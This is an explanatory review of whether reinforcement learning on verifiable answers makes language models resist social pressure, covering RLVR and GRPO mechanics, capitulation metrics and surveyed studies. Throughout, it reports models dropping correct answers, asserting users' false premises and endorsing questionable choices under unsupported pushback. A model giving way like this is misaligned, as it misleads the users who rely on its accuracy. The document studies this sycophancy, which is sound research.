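# Does reinforcement learning on correct answers make language models resist social pressure?

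## Training on verifiable answers, and how giving way to a user is measured

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an answer key checks a language model's final answer, and the reward depends on the result. Developers use it mainly to train models on mathematics, programming and other tasks that have right answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy in order to agree with or flatter a user. The practical question is whether a model trained with RLVR keeps a right answer when a user objects without giving a reason.

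Suppose a user asks a model to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model groups them into ten pairs that each sum to 21 and answers 210. The user writes, "I don't think that's right," and the model apologises and changes its answer to 200. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes a similar exchange from a real session. ChatGPT gave the correct option, (b), on a statistics question, and the student insisted on (a) without giving a reason. ChatGPT kept its answer for a few turns, switched to (a), went back to (b), and ended on (a).

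Pushback is a message that disputes a model's earlier answer without offering evidence. It can be a bare challenge, which names no other answer ("Are you sure?"), or it can propose a named alternative ("I think it's 200"). Capitulation is dropping a correct answer after either kind of pushback, and is one of several forms of sycophancy.

### The stages of training

A chat model is trained in stages, and developers of open models often release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, at the end of each. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The largest took about 56 days to train, including 47 for pre-training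 and its extensions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model to imitate example replies to instructions, so the model learns to answer them. Preference tuning then uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method in open models, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. An older method fits a separate reward model to the pairs and trains the language model to raise its scores. The pairs need not reflect human preferences. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the better reply in each pair came from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a very small one, with no person choosing between them.

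Outcome-rewarded RL is usually the last stage of training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They kept the usual setup of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

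This last stage changes some models much more than others. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 76.2% after SFT, 84.3% after DPO and 87.6% after RLVR, so the final stage added only 3.3 points. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that skipped SFT and went straight from the base model into 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A finding that RLVR did not change how Tülu 3 responds to pushback would therefore be weak evidence about R1-Zero.

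The order of the training stages is also a convention. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of several open models, and one of them, Apertus 1.5, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. DeepSeek-R1, the finished counterpart of R1-Zero, alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning. It starts with SFT on a small set of conversational examples, followed by reinforcement learning, another round of SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning that adds reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness to the answer checks. The RL stage for Olmo 3's reasoning model also uses more than answer checks. About a fifth of its prompts are general chat, and another language model scores the replies to those between 0 and 1. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the RL stage can therefore capture the effect of that judge as well as the effect of the answer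 key.

### One step of outcome-rewarded RL

The most widely copied algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Tülu 3 used PPO, an older related algorithm that needs a second model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to do. GRPO gets that estimate from the other attempts at the same problem.

Take a single problem. The model writes eight solutions to it, with some randomness so that they differ. (Eight is a realistic number: *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, used groups of eight to train Olmo 3 7B, while DeepSeek-R1 used 16 and DeepSeekMath 64.) The verifier compares each final answer with the key. Three match, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.375. Each solution then receives an advantage, a number that tells the training how much to encourage or discourage it:

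advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is 0.484, so a correct solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Ettinger and colleagues leave out the division because it inflates the weight of problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their advantages are therefore +0.625 and −0.375. With either method, the update makes the tokens of the three correct solutions more probable and those of the five wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far any one step can go. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

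Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a sound derivation. If the model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, the mistaken steps are reinforced along with the rest. More importantly for this question, each episode starts with a problem and ends with the model's answer, with no user to dispute it. In this standard form, the reward never depends on how the model responds to an objection, so any effect on capitulation must generalize from solving problems alone.

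### The two-turn test

Researchers use a short conversation to measure whether a model gives way to a user. The model answers a question that has a known answer, a scripted user pushes back, and the model answers again. Researchers score each answer as right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented model that gets 70 of 100 questions right at first.

| | Right after pushback | Wrong after pushback |
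|---|---|---|
| **Right at first (70)** | 49 kept | 21 capitulations |
| **Wrong at first (30)** | 9 corrections | 21 still wrong |

The capitulation rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model drops, here 21 of 70, or 30%. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects, here 9 of 30, also 30%. The rates are equal, but accuracy falls from 70% to 58% because the model started with more correct answers than wrong ones. Any report of the test should include both rates, since a model could reach a capitulation rate of zero by never revising an answer.

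The best-known early version of the test is the FlipFlop experiment, now mainly of historical interest. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested ten models of that period, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on seven classification tasks with five wordings of the challenge. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy dropped by 17%. The wording made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by about 23. Every model lost accuracy, even though each changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. GPT-4, for instance, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points. The arithmetic above explains part of this. The rest is due to models replacing one wrong answer with another, which makes FlipFlop's rate for wrong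 answers higher than a true correction rate.

The imbalance persists in small models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model over two turns and found that they abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

Some replies fit none of the four categories. Laban and colleagues found that models often rambled after the challenge without confirming or changing their answer, and they added a third turn asking for a final answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies responses that commit to no answer as "retracted" and excludes them from its count of flips. Counting retractions together with switches to a wrong answer can reverse which of two conditions looks worse. Published capitulation rates do not all follow the same rule,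 so small differences between studies deserve little weight.

Models also change their answers without any pressure, simply because someone asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this by replaying each conversation with the line of pushback and again with only that line deleted, then subtracting the second rate of change from the first. On their hardest arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers even with the pushback deleted, and an ordinary test would have counted those changes as giving way. Across eleven frontier models, the ranking when a user asserts the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to the ranking when a user merely challenges the answer. On moral vignettes, GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points under a fairly confident opposing opinion and by 5 under a hedged doubt, while Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22. Tests that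 only challenge an answer therefore cannot substitute for tests that assert a different one.

The same experiments show why a single rate of changed answers is a poor summary. When shown an opposing opinion on the arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, mostly because it recalculated. Haiku 4.5 instead gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

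*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes yielding to feedback that contains no new information from revising a wrong answer when relevant evidence arrives. A good assistant rarely yields to such feedback and readily revises its answer given evidence, but a training method that lowers the capitulation rate might reduce both behaviors.

### Two neighbouring behaviours

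Much of the literature on sycophancy measures something other than capitulation, in which a model gives up an answer it has already given. In one common design, the user's claim ("I think the answer is B") appears in the first prompt, next to the question, before the model has answered. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) sent the same sentence to open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, either in the first prompt or as a reply to the model's answer. The post-trained models went along with the claim on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly alone when it was in the first prompt, and on 61 to 100% when it was a reply. A result about claims in the first prompt is thus weak evidence about capitulation, even for the same model and the same words.

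The other design tests whether a model agrees with a user's opinions, such as political or philosophical views. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) distinguishes this from factual sycophancy because several opinions may be acceptable and a user may reasonably want a reply suited to their own. These questions have no answer key, so neither a capitulation rate nor an outcome reward applies to them.

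### Firmness and push

Two models with the same capitulation rate may have it for different reasons. One may give the user's word little weight. Another may give it a great deal of weight but start so far ahead that the answer survives. Yao and colleagues separate the two with a pair of quantities that they read from the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Write *a* for the model's own answer and *x* for the one the challenger names:

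firmness = log p(*a*) − log p(*x*), before any challenge

push = firmness − [log p(*a*) − log p(*x*)], with the bracket taken after the challenge

Firmness is how far the model's answer leads the challenger's, and push is how much the challenge reduces that lead. The challenger's answer can win only if push is at least as large as firmness.

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the challenger's answer 0.05, its firmness is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. A second model with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 has a firmness of 0.92. A push of 2 reduces the first model's lead to 0.89, so its own answer is still about 2.4 times as likely as the challenger's, down from 18 times. The same push reduces the second model's lead to −1.08, so the challenger's answer becomes about 3 times as likely as its own, and the model switches. A two-turn test would record that only the second model gave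 way, though the user's message moved both by the same amount.

De Marez and colleagues had earlier made much the same division, between "truth margin" and "manipulation sensitivity", in 56 open models facing claims in the first prompt. They caution that a model whose log-probabilities are more spread out will shift further in absolute terms under the same pressure, so they also express each shift in units of the model's own spread. Yao and colleagues account for unequal leads by sorting questions into five bands of firmness and making comparisons within each band. This is necessary because post-training raises firmness considerably.

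The method has two limits that matter for outcome-rewarded RL. When a user challenges an answer without proposing another, there is no *x*, so the push can't be computed and the only measure is how often the model abandons its answer. The figures also come from the single token where the model picks a letter. Models trained by RLVR typically write out long reasoning before they answer, and a push measured at one token may not describe what happens when a model has several thousand tokens in which to recheck its work or find reasons to abandon it.

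### Four positions

Researchers could expect four results from outcome-rewarded RL. It may teach resistance, because a model that has learned to derive and check its answers has grounds for keeping them. It may leave behaviour under pushback unchanged, because the training problems include no user objections. Preference tuning and chat training may bring deference back, regardless of any gain in accuracy from RL. Or RL may make a model more deferential, for example if it strengthens a habit of reconsidering that a user's unsupported doubt can also trigger.

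## The case that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to keep them

The optimistic case starts from how the reward is computed. If a model is asked for the sum of 1 to 20, a verification function gives full marks to 210 and none to 200, even if the user would have preferred 200. A reward model fitted to human preferences, by contrast, can score an agreeable reply above a correct one. The reward in outcome-rewarded RL therefore does nothing to strengthen any tendency to agree that the model already has.

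The training should also favour checking. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem include a check of the working, and 60% of those reach the right answer, compared with 40% of the rest. The mean reward is 0.5, so (leaving out the division by the standard deviation) attempts with a check have an average advantage of +0.1 and those without one have −0.1. The update therefore makes the checking steps more probable, even though nobody labelled them as good. DeepSeek-AI saw something like this in R1-Zero, which wrote longer solutions and re-examined earlier steps more often as training went on. A model with this habit can also check its work when a user writes "Are you sure?" If it adds the numbers again and still gets 210, it has a reason to keep its answer.

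A more accurate model also has less reason to change its answer when a user objects. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model is right half the time, an objection lowers the chance that its answer is correct from 50% to 25%, and it should probably change its answer. If it is right 95% of the time, the same objection lowers the chance only to 86%. Outcome-rewarded RL makes models more accurate, at least in mathematics and programming. An objection from a scripted user who objects to every answer provides no information, so it doesn't alter the chance of being correct at either level of accuracy.

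In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) hypothesize that "the explicit derivation process provides an anchoring effect against social pressure", and that a model that reached an answer by rigorous steps should be able to defend it. This version of the argument attributes the resistance to the written derivation and does not involve the reward. To extend it to RLVR, one must also assume that the reward taught the model to derive and check its answers, and that this habit carries over to a turn of conversation that the training never included.

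### Models mostly keep what they can work out

The best support for a link between solving a problem and keeping the correct answer comes from logic puzzles. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with reasoning switched off. After each model was asked a question, a scripted user pushed a particular wrong answer three times. A solver computed the smallest number of clues needed to refute each wrong answer, as a measure of how hard the user's claim was to check. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. The puzzles came in pairs with identical clues but different questions, and all eight models gave way more often on the harder question.

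Yang and colleagues then split the hard puzzles by whether a model could reliably solve them, judging by its first answers in the other runs of the same puzzle. Models conceded in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about puzzles they could not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the counts were 1 of 80 and 13 of 24. The models that held firm often checked the user's answer in their replies and quoted the clue that ruled it out. Yang and colleagues attribute resistance to this checking rather than to a lack of politeness.

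This partly supports the optimistic position. When a model can't solve a puzzle, its first answer is usually already wrong, so adopting the user's wrong answer usually isn't capitulation. Only the 3.5% figure comes close to a capitulation rate, and it was low even without reasoning. RLVR could therefore reduce the number of wrong answers that users talk models into by helping models solve more problems, without changing how often they abandon correct answers.

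### SYCON Bench

Supporters of this position can most readily cite the comparison in SYCON Bench, which Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They tested 17 models in five-turn conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply still held the expected position. The benchmark's "turn of flip" is the average number of turns, out of five, before a model first departs from that position. Its "number of flips" is how often the model changes sides from one turn to the next. A model that holds for two turns, departs, returns and departs again has a turn of flip of 2 and three flips.

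The conversations cover three situations. In 100 debates, the model receives a stance to defend and the user repeats the same disagreement four times without an argument. In 200 others the user asks for advice on the basis of a stereotype, and in the remaining 200 the question contains a false factual premise that the user then insists on. Two developers supplied a reasoning model and a conventional one:

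| | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate: turn of flip** | 4.85 | 4.16 | 4.97 | 4.67 |
| **Debate: number of flips** | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| **Stereotypes: turn of flip** | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.31 | 1.23 |
| **False premises: turn of flip** | 3.21 | 2.88 | 2.98 | 2.92 |

The reasoning model does better in every row, and Hong and colleagues conclude that reasoning optimization strengthens resistance. They also found that when models failed, conventional models tended to affirm the user's assumption immediately, while reasoning models gave in gradually, after setting out arguments and context.

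It is unclear how much of this bears on keeping a right answer. The debate stances are assigned, so the model has no derivation to go back to, and a high score may only show that it follows the instruction to defend a side. The stereotype questions have no answer key. The false-premise questions are more relevant, but they show the smallest differences, a third of a turn for DeepSeek and 0.06 of a turn for OpenAI. Hong and colleagues repeated the test with four other system prompts, and GPT-4o beat o3-mini on false premises under all four (3.25 against 3.09 under one of them). R1 also beat V3 under all four, though by only 0.02 under one. The direction of the DeepSeek result is therefore reasonably stable, but the direction of the OpenAI result is not.

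Model size matters much more than either. In the debates, turn of flip rose from 0.83 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 4.90 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The larger Qwen slightly beat R1, even though it is not a reasoning model.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SYCON Bench follows a fixed script and doesn't distinguish yielding to pressure from changing position for good reason. A model that never changed its mind would get a perfect debate score, and SYCON Bench has no measure like the correction rate to detect this.

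### Eight rounds of false challenges

Li and colleagues ran a more relevant test, using 700 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They challenged only the answers a model got right, with eight rounds of challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", rudeness, claims of expertise and suggestions of a specific wrong answer. Each round counts for less than half as much as the one before, so an early lapse lowers the score more than all later ones combined. Eight of nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the only conventional model in the comparison, with small to moderate effects of 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations.

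The exception is Claude 4.5. It had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models, at 94.9%, but on the questions it first answered correctly, it averaged only 86.3% over the eight rounds, below GPT-4o's 91.3%. GPT-OSS-120B dropped a right answer at least once in 30 of 621 conversations (5%), compared with 260 of 643 (40%) for R1 and 347 of 664 (52%) for Claude 4.5. Many of these lapses were temporary, and the most common pattern was a return to the right answer after two or more wrong rounds. Still, these models all reason at length, so something else must explain much of the tenfold difference among them. Li and colleagues suggest that particular training objectives or alignment strategies may have made Claude and R1 more susceptible.

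The idea that accuracy gives a model grounds for firmness assumes that the model can tell its sound derivations from its unsound ones. Li and colleagues also found evidence against that assumption. They estimated confidence from the probabilities of the words in which a model states its answer. It averaged 93.5% and had almost no relation to correctness (a correlation of 0.07). A model that is equally sure of all its answers may be right to hold its ground on average, but it can't use its confidence to decide when to do so.

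Five multimodal reasoning models show a similar spread. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asked the models questions about images. When a model answered correctly, they pressed it in various ways to accept a wrong answer. Grok 4.2 adopted the wrong answer 10.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 23.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.2% and Mistral Small 4 54.5%. The experiment included no conventional model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helped. But it does rule out the claim that training a model to reason is enough to make it keep its correct answers about images under pressure.

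### A comparison that found little difference

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) conflicts with the SYCON Bench results. It compared three reasoning models with three others: o3 with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, were genuine. The user then told the model it was wrong and asserted the opposite verdict, whatever the model had answered. The reasoning models abandoned a correct verdict in 17.3% of trials and the others in 21.5%, but Jittham reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = .156). The share of reviews judged genuine rose by 11.3 percentage points in the reasoning models and 11.0 in the others. Jittham concludes that reasoning gives a model a better starting point but no protection against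 drift.

Both percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the first verdict was wrong and the model had no correct answer to abandon. As a share of initially correct verdicts, capitulation was about 26.5% for the reasoning models and 38.7% for the comparison models. The gap comes from two of the three pairs. R1 capitulated on about 31% of its correct verdicts and V3 on 53%, while Sonnet capitulated on 24% and Haiku on 41%. In the third pair, o3 and GPT-4.1 were nearly level at 24% and 23%. The reasoning models also corrected more of their initially wrong verdicts, about 19% against 12%, so they were not simply more reluctant to change their answers.

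The matching 11-point rises are even weaker evidence. They measure how often a model calls a review genuine, but the user argued against each verdict, so agreeing with the user sometimes meant calling a review fake. GPT-4.1 also called 92.5% of the reviews genuine at the start, so that rate could not rise much.

The recalculated rates are weak evidence too. Across the six models, the changes of verdict that Jittham reports should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. The task is also a poor test of the argument. A model can recompute a sum or recheck a clue, but it can't work out whether a stranger really stayed at a hotel, so a habit of checking is of little help.

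### Pairs from one model family

Comparing two models with the same developer, size and base removes some of the differences between them. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, the Think and Instruct variants of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used the false premises and stereotypes from SYCON Bench but replaced its script with a language model that plays a mistaken user and responds to each reply for up to 25 turns. They count a model as having collapsed when it asserts the user's false claim as a general truth in its own voice.

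On false premises, Think collapsed on 88% of the items and Instruct on 90%. These figures count as collapses the 37 of 100 items on which both failed to state the correct position at the start. On the other 63, the rates were still nearly equal, at 81% and 84%. On stereotypes, Think did clearly worse than Instruct, collapsing on 62% of items against 44%, the reverse of what SYCON Bench found for DeepSeek and OpenAI. Ettinger and colleagues gave both variants an RL stage with verifiable rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that kind of RL. The variants differ in their whole recipe, including Think's long reasoning before each reply.

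Among Qwen3 models, the Thinking version adopted a user's wrong answer less often than the Instruct version at the two larger sizes tested, but more often at the smallest. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, gave the models medical exam questions that each could answer correctly alone, adding a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong option. At 4 billion parameters, the Thinking model adopted the wrong option 27% of the time and the Instruct model 21%. The figures were 9% and 13% at 30 billion parameters, and 10% and 12% at 235 billion. Christophe and colleagues also write that Thinking models collapse when the user claims to be a medical expert, but their table doesn't support this for these six models, because it gives identical figures with and without the claim. The experiment is also weak evidence about capitulation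 because the wrong answer arrived with the question, before the model had given an answer of its own.

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen models fine-tuned to imitate R1's reasoning with ordinary Qwen models of the same size. Each model rated how confident scientists are in a claim about the climate while a user disputed the rating. The models trained on R1's output spread their probability more widely over the four possible ratings. Their fine-tuning didn't directly reward correct answers, so if anything the result suggests that copying a reasoning model's style doesn't make a model firmer.

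Tang and colleagues also tested four commercial models, and their results show why a short test shouldn't be taken as proof of resistance. On false premises, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed on 25% of items by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 42% to 74%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 50% to 92%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51% to 97%. In many of these collapses, the model's reasoning still contained the correct position. Yet the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, including Sonnet 5, gave up well-established facts in only 1.3% of conversations after three scripted pushes. The two studies used different questions, but they also challenged the models differently. When Tang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the fixed SYCON script instead of the adaptive user, its collapse rate at turn 5 was 20% rather than 50%.

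### Why these comparisons cannot isolate the reward

The label "reasoning model" describes how a model replies, and it is a poor guide to whether the model had outcome-rewarded RL. Tülu 3, for example, had a full RLVR stage but isn't classed as a reasoning model. A small difference between a reasoning model and a conventional one could therefore mean that the reward has no effect, or that it had already affected both models.

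The pairs usually differ in other ways as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a later model from a larger class than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Li and colleagues compare models from late 2025 with GPT-4o, from 2024. R1 and V3 are a better match because they share a base model. But R1's training also included SFT and reward models, either of which could change how it responds to objections, so its lead over V3 on SYCON Bench may not come from rewarding correct answers alone.

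The comparison may also be skewed because the models are tested on different questions, with the more accurate model tested on more of the hard ones it got right. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 was tested on about 664 right answers and GPT-4o on about 547. The extra answers are probably the ones any model would hold least firmly, which would make the more accurate model look worse than it is. Comparing the two only on questions both answered correctly would remove this bias, as would sorting questions by how firmly the models hold their answers.

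Then there is the reasoning that a model does after the challenge, before it replies. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, varied this in a single model, Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off. On the same questions and with the same bare challenge, Lee allowed it either 96 or 1,024 tokens before its final answer:

| Room to reply | Capitulation rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
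| **96 tokens** | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| **1,024 tokens** | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Pushback went from slightly harmful to clearly useful without any change to the weights. In all four settings where Lee tried both a short and a long limit, the correction rate was 6 to 31 points higher with the long one, while the capitulation rate changed by between −0.4 and +5.2 points. More room to reason helped the models correct mistakes but didn't help them keep right answers. The format of the reply can matter more than its length. OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when Lee made it name a letter at once, but it dropped 19.7% of its right answers when it could write freely first. If one model in a comparison reasons before it replies and the other does not, some of the difference between them will come from that.

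More reasoning can have a large effect with stronger models and harder problems. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna a second time with reasoning at its maximum. Sonnet's share of hard puzzles solved at the first attempt rose from 69.9% to 100%, and Luna's from 24.4% to 98.1%. The rate at which they adopted the user's wrong answer fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. This need not contradict Lee's result, because the two measure different things. Adoption includes puzzles that a model had wrong from the start, and most of the drop came from puzzles that the model had previously been unable to solve.

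Reasoning helps less when a question has no answer to check. Luna endorsed a user's questionable personal choices about 90% of the time with or without reasoning, though Sonnet's rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2% with it. *JaleesBench* (2026) reports a similar test on questions of spiritual counsel under six kinds of pressure, in which turning on thinking mode did not change how steadfast Gemma 4, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were.

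A defender of the optimistic position can argue that long reasoning is more than a confound in these comparisons. Outcome-rewarded RL is a large part of why such reasoning works, so a model that resists pressure because it rechecks its answer may be resisting because of its training. This is a reasonable claim about the model as people use it, but it doesn't establish that training made the model less inclined to defer. Only a weaker inclination to defer would predict firmness when the model must answer briefly or has no way to check. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing the same model before and after its RL stage, with the same limit on response length.

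## The case that the training leaves pushback behaviour untouched

A test before and after the RL stage might find no change in how a model responds to an objection. Standard outcome-rewarded RL includes no objections, so a model's response to pushback can change only as a side effect of learning to solve problems, and the reward doesn't depend on whether that side effect is good or bad.

This position is compatible with a lower capitulation rate. RL can make a model more confident in its right answers (raise its firmness), so that it gives up fewer of them when it meets the same objection. The position implies only that push will stay the same on questions where the model is equally firm.

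### What a training step can reach

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the quantity that RL minimizes as an average over training prompts *x* and the solutions *y* that the model writes for them:

loss = − average of [A(*x*, *y*) × log p(*y* | *x*)]

Here A is the advantage. A conversation *c* in which a user objects contributes to this average only if the training set contains it. But the model uses the same parameters to solve problems and to answer objections, so a step on one solution also changes the probability of a reply *r* to the objection. For a small step, the change is roughly:

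change in log p(*r* | *c*) ≈ step size × A × overlap

The overlap is the dot product of two gradients, one pointing in the direction that makes the solution more likely and the other in the direction that makes the reply to an objection more likely. Training leaves the reply untouched if the overlaps are close to zero or cancel out across solutions.

There is some reason to expect the solutions' effects on a reply to pushback to cancel out. In the earlier example with eight solutions, the three correct ones each had an advantage of +0.625 and the five wrong ones each had −0.375, which add up to zero. If all eight overlapped equally with the reply "I checked, and it's still 210", their effects on that reply would also add up to zero (ignoring clipping and differences in length). Only features that are more common in correct solutions than in wrong ones can have a lasting effect on the reply,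 and checking one's work could be such a feature. The overlaps also need not be small, because a conversation with an objection begins with the same kind of problem and solution that the model trained on.

### What the published recipes contain

The reports on Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 describe four sets of RL prompts in enough detail to look for challengers:

| | Rewarded by an answer key, tests or constraint checks | Scored by another model | Multi-turn items |
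|---|---|---|---|
| **Tülu 3** | 14,973 mathematics; 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints | None | None described |
| **Olmo 3 Think** | 30,186 mathematics; 23,110 programming; 30,186 instructions | 21,387 general chat (20%) | No share given |
| **Olmo 3 Instruct** | 64,000 mathematics; 20,000 programming; 38,000 instructions | 49,950 general chat (29%) | No share given |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | About 26,000 mathematics; 17,000 programming; 22,000 science; 15,000 logic | About 66,000 general requests (45%) | None described |

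Tülu 3 is the simplest case. Lambert and colleagues put several solved examples before each mathematics problem. Their final recipe uses only the verifiable reward, because adding a reward model's scores made the results noisier. The prompts for the instruction-following tasks draw on an older fine-tuning dataset, and Lambert and colleagues don't report whether any of them include earlier turns of a conversation. Either way, the reward for these tasks depends only on whether the reply meets the stated constraints.

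The lengths of DeepSeek-R1's training prompts also suggest that they were single problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, mathematics prompts average 122 tokens and science questions 161, which leaves little room for a previous answer and an objection to it. The general requests, which cover writing, factual questions and role-play, were used only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second RL stage, and R1-Zero never trained on them.

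Olmo 3 is not a pure test of verifiable rewards, because a language model judges the general chat in its RL stage. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compares some replies with a reference answer and scores others without one. Some prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that includes political debates. The judge's instructions mention the "conversation history" and include both helpfulness and accuracy as criteria. Some of these prompts could therefore contain a user who disagrees, and the judge could reward either standing firm or giving way.

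Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 directly from the base model, using only 13,314 mathematics problems. Comparing it with the base model would isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers. But a base model has not learned to hold a conversation, so its responses to a two-turn test would be hard to interpret.

### How narrowly RL changes a model

If RL changes little in a model beyond the skill it trains, the model will probably respond to pushback as it did before. One way to check is to count the parameters that change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after training (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*). RL left between 68.5% and 96% of parameters unchanged, including 86% in R1-Zero, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They suggest that RL changes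 fewer parameters because it mostly trains a model on text close to what it would already write, which requires less adjustment.

These counts are weak evidence that behaviour stays the same. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed is about 94 billion, enough to produce its large gain on AIME. The changes also reach nearly every part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, so many tiny changes could go uncounted. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that training a randomly chosen 1% of parameters, or fewer, can match full RLVR. This suggests that many different small sets of parameters would suffice, and that a sparse update need not be confined to a separate part of the model that handles mathematics.

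Training without outcome rewards can also produce sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL, and 81.4% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 did not change during its DPO stage. If sparse updates meant that training left responses to pushback unchanged, then preference tuning would leave them unchanged too.

Testing what a model can still do after training is more informative. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT or RL (GRPO with a reward for success). They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. RL improved the new skill while leaving these scores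 nearly unchanged, whereas SFT improved it but caused substantial forgetting. The gap was widest for mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's replies on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification network. Sparsity did not predict forgetting consistently. In the small network, they also calculated which set of correct labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the model close to the original, which it does by training the model on its own attempts.

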